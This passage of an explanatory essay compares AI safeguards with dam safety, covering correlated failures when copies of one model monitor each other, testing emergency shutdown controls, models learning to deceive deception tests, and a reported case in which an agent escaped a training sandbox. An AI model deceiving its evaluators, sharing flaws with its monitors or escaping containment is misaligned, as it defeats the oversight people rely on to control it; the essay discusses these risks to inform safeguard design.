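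Separate safeguards help only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would all fail together one time in a million. If a single flaw that disables all three turns up one time in 1,000, they would fail together about 1,000 times as often. If a company used copies of the same model to monitor each other, the copies could easily share such a flaw.

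A backup can also be broken without anyone noticing. In February 2017, water flowed over the emergency spillway at California's Oroville Dam for the first time since the dam opened in 1968. The flow was a small fraction of what the spillway was meant to carry, but it eroded the hillside below, and officials ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate. AI companies would need to test their emergency controls regularly, including the ability to shut a model down.

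This approach works best where people can stop or reverse the harm. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has read them. For harms like that, it would have to prevent the first failure or rely on defences outside its control, such as public health systems.

### Storms don't adapt

The comparison with dams has a weakness here because attackers, unlike storms, look for the weakest safeguard and tell other people about it. A safeguard that stops 99% of today's attacks may stop a much smaller share next month, once attackers have switched to the ones that work. Bloomfield and Rushby add that ordinary users adapt too, and use systems in ways their designers never imagined.

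AI models can adapt as well. The engineer writing for MIRI warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive more skilfully, which would hide a failure that had been visible. Floods don't pose this problem, because building a higher dam doesn't make the river's depth harder to measure.

Limits on inputs can partly take the place of a natural limit, because they don't depend on how the model behaves. A model can't get more computation from a data centre than the chips there can perform, even if it behaves deceptively. A physical limit is therefore much easier to trust than a refusal trained into the model.

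Limits on access are less secure, because software usually enforces them and a capable model may find a flaw in that software. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain it. Enforcement therefore has to rest with something the model can't change, such as a bank, a separate computer or a person who holds the only key.

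Companies adapt to limits too. A cap on pretraining would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned, and a cap on computation would encourage them to find better algorithms. Regulators would have to keep revising the limits even if no model tried to get around them.
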